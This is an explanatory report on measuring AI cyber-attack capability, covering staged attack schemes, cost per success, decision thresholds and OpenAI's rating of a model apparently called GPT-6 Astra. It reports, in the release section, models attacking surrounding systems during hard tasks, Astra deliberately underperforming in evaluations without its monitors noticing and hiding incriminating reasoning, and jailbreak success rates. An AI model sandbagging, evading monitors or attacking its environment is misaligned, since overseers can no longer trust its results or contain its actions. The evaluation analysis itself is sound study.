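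The Unified Kill Chain, which Paul Pols proposed in a 2017 thesis, combines the kill chain with ATT&CK. It has 18 phases, including social engineering and several for movement inside the network. As in ATT&CK, the order is not fixed, and an attacker can skip, repeat or reorder phases.

The new scheme describes an attack much better than the old one, but as a measure it has the same problem with different numbers. For example, an exercise might have an agent start on one machine inside a company, explore the network, gain higher privileges, steal passwords, move to other machines, gather files and copy them out.

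| Scheme | Where the six activities belong | Share of the scheme covered |
|---|---|---|
| Original kill chain | Arguably all in actions on objectives | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| Kill chain as used by Guo and colleagues | Command and control, and actions on objectives | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| Unified Kill Chain | Six phases | 6 of 18 (33%) |
| ATT&CK, October 2026 | Six tactics | 6 of 15 (40%) |

The agent did exactly the same thing in each row.

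### Measuring something else

The main alternatives avoid counting stages, and each loses something that a list of stages would have kept.

| Measure | What researchers record | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Whether the attacker reached the goal | How close the failures came, and where they stopped |
| Time | How long a successful attack took | Failed attempts, and how easy the attack was to detect |
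| Cost per success | All spending, including on failures, divided by successes | The harm done, and any progress before the first success |
| Attack graph | Which routes to the goal the attacker could complete | Routes that nobody thought to include |

These measures can rank agents differently. Suppose one agent succeeds in 1 of 10 runs at $50 each, and the successful run takes two hours. Another succeeds in all 10 runs at $200 each, and every run takes ten hours. The first agent is faster when it succeeds, but each success costs $500, compared with $200 for the second. The first agent is at a further disadvantage if its failures alert the defenders, which none of these figures measure.

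Cost per success also changes with prices. If a developer halved what it charges for a model, the cost of an attack would fall without any change in ability. This helps when estimating how many people can afford to attack, but it complicates tracking AI progress. Rodriguez and colleagues would also record how much expertise the user needs and how easily the AI can repeat a task against many targets, both of which matter for judging uplift.

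An attack graph maps the positions an attacker can reach and the actions that lead from one to another. At Fennick, one route to the designs might start with Owen's computer, another with a stolen password and a third with a neglected web server. If all three pass through the same file server, protecting that server would block them all. A table of stages can't show this, because it doesn't record which steps depend on which.

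Someone has to draw the attack graph, which is difficult because the number of routes grows quickly. Three options at each of five points give 243 routes, and a real network has far more. CyScenarioBench keeps this manageable by using attack trees, which are simpler than attack graphs, in scenarios that Irregular builds itself. Even in these scenarios, Irregular admits that its methods for tracking how errors accumulate over a long attack are still coarse.

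For tests of whole attacks, it makes most sense to report the outcome and the cost per success first, and to use stage labels to show where failed runs stopped. This keeps the useful part of a staged framework without adding up steps of unequal difficulty.

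## How much evidence is enough for a decision?

Even when a test is well reported, the right response to the result depends on who is deciding. A developer, a government and the managers of Fennick could all read the same account of GPT-6.2 Astra and sensibly react in different ways, because being wrong would have different consequences for each of them.

In the simplest case, a precaution costs *C* and prevents a loss *L* if an attack comes. It is worth taking if the chance *p* that it will be needed satisfies

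*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

If the theft of its designs would cost Fennick $2 million, a separate login that costs $20,000 and would stop the theft is worthwhile when the chance of theft is above 1%. Closing the whole network for a month might cost $1 million, so it would make sense only if that chance were above 50%. Modest evidence that AI agents can move through company networks is therefore enough to justify the separate login, but far too little to justify closing the network.

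| Decision | Cost of too much caution | Cost of too little | Reasonable standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a company's defences | Money and staff time, though most measures also stop human attackers | A break-in | A plausible threat |
| Warning the public | Wasted effort, and less attention to the next warning | Organisations prepare too late | A stated likelihood |
| Restricting a feature | Defenders lose a useful tool | Attackers gain one | Good reason to think the model may have the ability |
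| Releasing a model | Lost revenue, and defenders wait longer | Attackers get help, permanently if anyone can download the model | Good evidence that the safeguards work |

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI says that a model meets it by satisfying either of two conditions:

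- The model can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and build working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- The model can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach this level. That was enough for OpenAI to tighten its procedures. It monitored every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing, and planned to have governments and outside organisations test it. On 1 September OpenAI announced that the model met the threshold, and two days later it began the release.

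Some of the evidence for this change was weaker than it looked. The perfect score on ExploitBench, for example, does little to show whether the model can find new flaws. On OpenAI's newer set of browser flaws, however, the model also found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test. The best evidence came from expert-led assessments. Against a hardened browser, the model built a chain of exploits that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to get from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

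These results are impressive, but a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. OpenAI's announcement doesn't state how many systems the experts tried or how much they helped, although the first condition excludes human intervention. OpenAI's summary of the threshold is looser than that condition, because it requires only that no person guides "each step" and omits the phrase about all severity levels. OpenAI also doesn't say which of the two conditions the model met, though the summary resembles the first.

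On the published evidence, GPT-6 Astra was either past the threshold or close to it, depending on how one reads "many". OpenAI was still right to apply the rating. If the rating was wrong, some defenders had to wait longer for a useful tool, which is a small harm compared with treating a Critical model as an ordinary one.

Outsiders could check little of this at the time. OpenAI didn't name the browser or the operating system, and it was still reporting the two zero-days to the people who could fix them. Irregular independently reported that the model had found zero-days, but left out the technical details because the flaws might still be in systems people use. That is a good reason for secrecy, but OpenAI could still have published hashes of its findings, as Anthropic does.

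The most useful outside check came three months after the decision. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI thinks its Zero Energy results support the Critical rating for both Astra models. The results mainly concern the second condition, since the models received a goal and had to work out the rest. But that condition requires a complete attack, which the test didn't cover. A router error let the models skip the beginning, and according to TecnoAndroid's *GPT 6.2 Astra buca una rete protetta in 5 ore*, the test stopped once a model had the administrator's credential, so it didn't show whether the model could steal data or damage anything.

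### From the rating to the release

The rating was a claim about what the model could do. To release the model, OpenAI also needed evidence that people could not misuse it and that it would not cause harm on its own.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but someone who tried ten different jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. That figure overstates the danger because refusals are only one safeguard. OpenAI also runs separate programs that look for misuse, and at first it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

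OpenAI built tests based on the Hugging Face incident to see what the model would do by itself. It gave models very hard tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The announcement doesn't say how many tests there were, and zero attempts in 30 tests would be much less reassuring than zero in 300.

OpenAI concluded that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. That may well be true, but the evidence for it is less direct than the evidence for the rating, even though a mistake about the safeguards would have worse consequences.

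### Ruling in and ruling out

One sound demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something. If GPT-6 Astra has escaped a browser's sandbox once, later failures don't change the fact that it can. To confirm that a demonstration is sound, evaluators have to check that the model didn't look up the answer, remember a published exploit or get help from a person. A claim that a model can do something "reliably", or in "many" systems, needs more than one demonstration.

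A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the test may not have brought it out. Let *q* be the chance, before the test, that the model has the ability, and *d* the chance that the test would reveal it. If models without the ability always fail, the chance that the model has it despite failing is

*q*(1 − *d*) ÷ (*q*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *q*)

If *q* is 50% and a test reveals the ability 60% of the time when a model has it, a model that fails still has a 29% chance of having the ability. If the test revealed it 95% of the time, that chance would be 5%. Passing the weaker test would raise the chance to 98%, even if one in a hundred models without the ability passed because of a fault in the test.

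Repeating a weak test adds little evidence if the model keeps failing for the same reason. To rule out an ability, evaluators therefore need to try hard to elicit it, with skilled people, good tools, a large budget and safeguards switched off. They also need to test a broad range of targets, because a model that can't get through one network may get through another.

A low score from a newer model such as GPT-6 Astra is less reassuring than the same score from an older one. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly in evaluations on purpose, the model could do so without the monitors detecting it. Astra is also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write anything incriminating in its reasoning. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that it hides its abilities without being told to.

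It's easier to rule out a dangerous capability when a model falls far short of it. GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, and it's hard to imagine better tools getting it to the end. A developer can't be as confident about a model near the threshold, and it may be wiser to act as though the model has already crossed it. Any conclusion that a model lacks a capability goes out of date when tools improve or computing gets cheaper.

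### Thresholds at other companies

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the thresholds of its member companies as they stood in January 2026. Anthropic rewrote its policy the following month, so its wording may have changed. The last column in this table is an inference from each company's wording.

| Company | Threshold in January 2026 | Evidence that would establish it |
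|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding new chains of zero-days or running large intrusions that are hard to detect | Exploits against real software, or attacks on a range with working detection; a comparison with unaided attackers for "enhances" |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | A measure of uplift, plus estimates of how many attackers would use it and how much damage they would do |
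| Meta (first of three) | The model automatically takes over a company-sized network protected by best practice | Success against a large, fully updated network |

The same result could cross one company's threshold but not another's. GPT-6 Astra's chain of exploits in a hardened browser is very close to the first example in Anthropic's wording. It is much weaker evidence that the model has crossed Google DeepMind's threshold, because a new exploit may add little harm if attackers already have easier ways in. Zero Energy would not quite meet Meta's threshold, because the network was small and not fully updated.

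Google DeepMind's threshold is the closest to what most people care about, which makes it the hardest to measure. Murray and colleagues had to use expert guesses for most of the numbers in this kind of calculation. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds are easier to test, but a model could cross them without causing more harm.

All three companies also use words that leave room for judgement, such as "significantly" and "sufficient". The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there is no agreement on how much uplift is significant, or on what counts as best practice in security. Two companies could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same test and both claim to have followed their own rules.

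The Forum also found that almost all thresholds concern uplift to people, mostly people with little skill. But of the more than 40 public documents on cyber evaluations that it lists, only two include an uplift study, both from 2024. The list is incomplete and omits RAND's trial, but developers have mostly set thresholds about people and then tested models on their own. The frameworks also contain little about help for highly skilled groups, who could do the most harm.

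### What the Forum and NIST recommend

The Forum recommends that developers decide on the basis of cumulative evidence, since a single test will rarely settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. It admits that nobody yet knows which combination of tests is enough. It suggests five strong indicators: whether a model can help plan attacks, find new zero-day exploits, develop complex malware, gain further privileges inside a network, and attack a hardened target by itself. For each, developers should ask whether the model does significantly better than the resources attackers already have.

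Cumulative evidence is the right standard for concluding that a model lacks an ability, but it is too strict for concluding that a model has one. A verified escape from a sandbox is still evidence of ability even if the same model scores badly on written questions. Several tests can also share a weakness. If none of them includes a defender, even ten tests may not show whether a security team would catch the model.

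Comparing a model with existing resources is called the marginal-risk approach. NIST, the US government's standards agency, also uses it in its 2025 draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models. But the result depends on what developers compare the model with. If ten models in a row each make attackers 10% more productive than the last, every release looks fairly harmless, yet together they make attackers about 2.6 times as productive. Developers can detect this cumulative increase by also comparing each model with a fixed starting point, such as the tools available before any of the ten came out.

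### Advice without proof

Peter Haigh of the NCSC was careful not to overstate the Zero Energy result, but he still followed it with urgent advice. According to Help Net Security, he told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days. He also said they should replace or take offline any internet-facing systems they can't scan, update or monitor, and until then assume that someone may already have broken in.

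The advice makes sense if attacks are likely enough to justify its cost, and most of it would also help against human attackers. Haigh said that none of the advice was new. AISI was similarly careful in interpreting its result. Mathur quotes it as saying that a real attacker would still have to put the model's abilities to practical use, get into the network, and avoid or outrun the defenders.

The NCSC had been giving similar advice on much weaker evidence. Clarke reports in *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers* that in April the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, wanted organisations to improve their defences with "10 times urgency", though he also said that the new models were "not finding new attacks" and that AI was not yet a national security threat.

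The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that by November the NCSC thought it "highly likely" that ransomware using AI-powered malware would hit Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. On the standard scale that the NCSC and other British intelligence analysts use, "highly likely" means roughly 80–90%, which the headline's "must expect" doesn't convey. Using the scale lets the NCSC warn people before it has proof, and lets others check later how often its warnings come true.

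Some of the advice is hard to follow safely. A hospital that takes more than a year to install updates can't start installing them within hours without a real risk of breaking something that patients need. Infosecurity Magazine's account suggests that Haigh meant internet-connected systems, where the case for speed is strongest.

His forecast is less certain than his advice. He expects open models to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027, because AISI's work suggests open models are four to six months behind. In July, however, AISI had warned that its comparison didn't predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Organisations may still have to act on the forecast. If Fennick needs a year to replace its old servers, it can't wait for proof that a downloadable model can break into them.

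### What a report should disclose

Developers sometimes have good reason to withhold the details of a flaw. They can nearly always disclose the conditions of a test, and readers need at least ten of them:

- Model version. The Frontier Model Forum describes testing as close to release as possible, because late training can improve a model. Mythos Preview's results on The Last Ones came from two versions with the same name.
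- Safeguards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of zero on SecCodePLT looks like a lack of ability unless the reader knows that it refused most of the requests.
- Tools. The Forum warns that developers' results are hard to compare because each gives its models different tools. On CVE-Bench, the software around the model made a fivefold difference.
- Budget. A small token limit would have hidden every completion of The Last Ones. Reports should also say what a cost includes. TecnoAndroid notes that the price of the fastest Zero Energy run leaves out the computers that hosted the network and the system that monitored the model.
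- Number of runs, including failures. Without it, nobody can tell how reassuring GPT-6 Astra's clean record in OpenAI's traps is.
- Human help. The claim that AI did 80–90% of the GTG-1002 campaign left out the people who built the software that directed it.
- Starting access. Constantin writes that GPT-6.2 Astra "broke into" a company network. Her article goes on to mention the misconfiguration, but a reader who stops at the first sentence could easily think that the model got through the outer defences.
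- Defences present. Irregular and OpenAI both reported that GPT-6 Astra had exploited a browser. Irregular had switched the sandbox off, while in OpenAI's assessment the model had to escape it.
- Comparators. The Forum asks for a comparison with the resources attackers already have. Readers also need to know which other models took the test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers only OpenAI's models, so it can't show that they are ahead of anyone else's.
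- Known faults, with corrections when new ones turn up. Anthropic's count of unreviewed reports to maintainers was too high until it found the duplicates.
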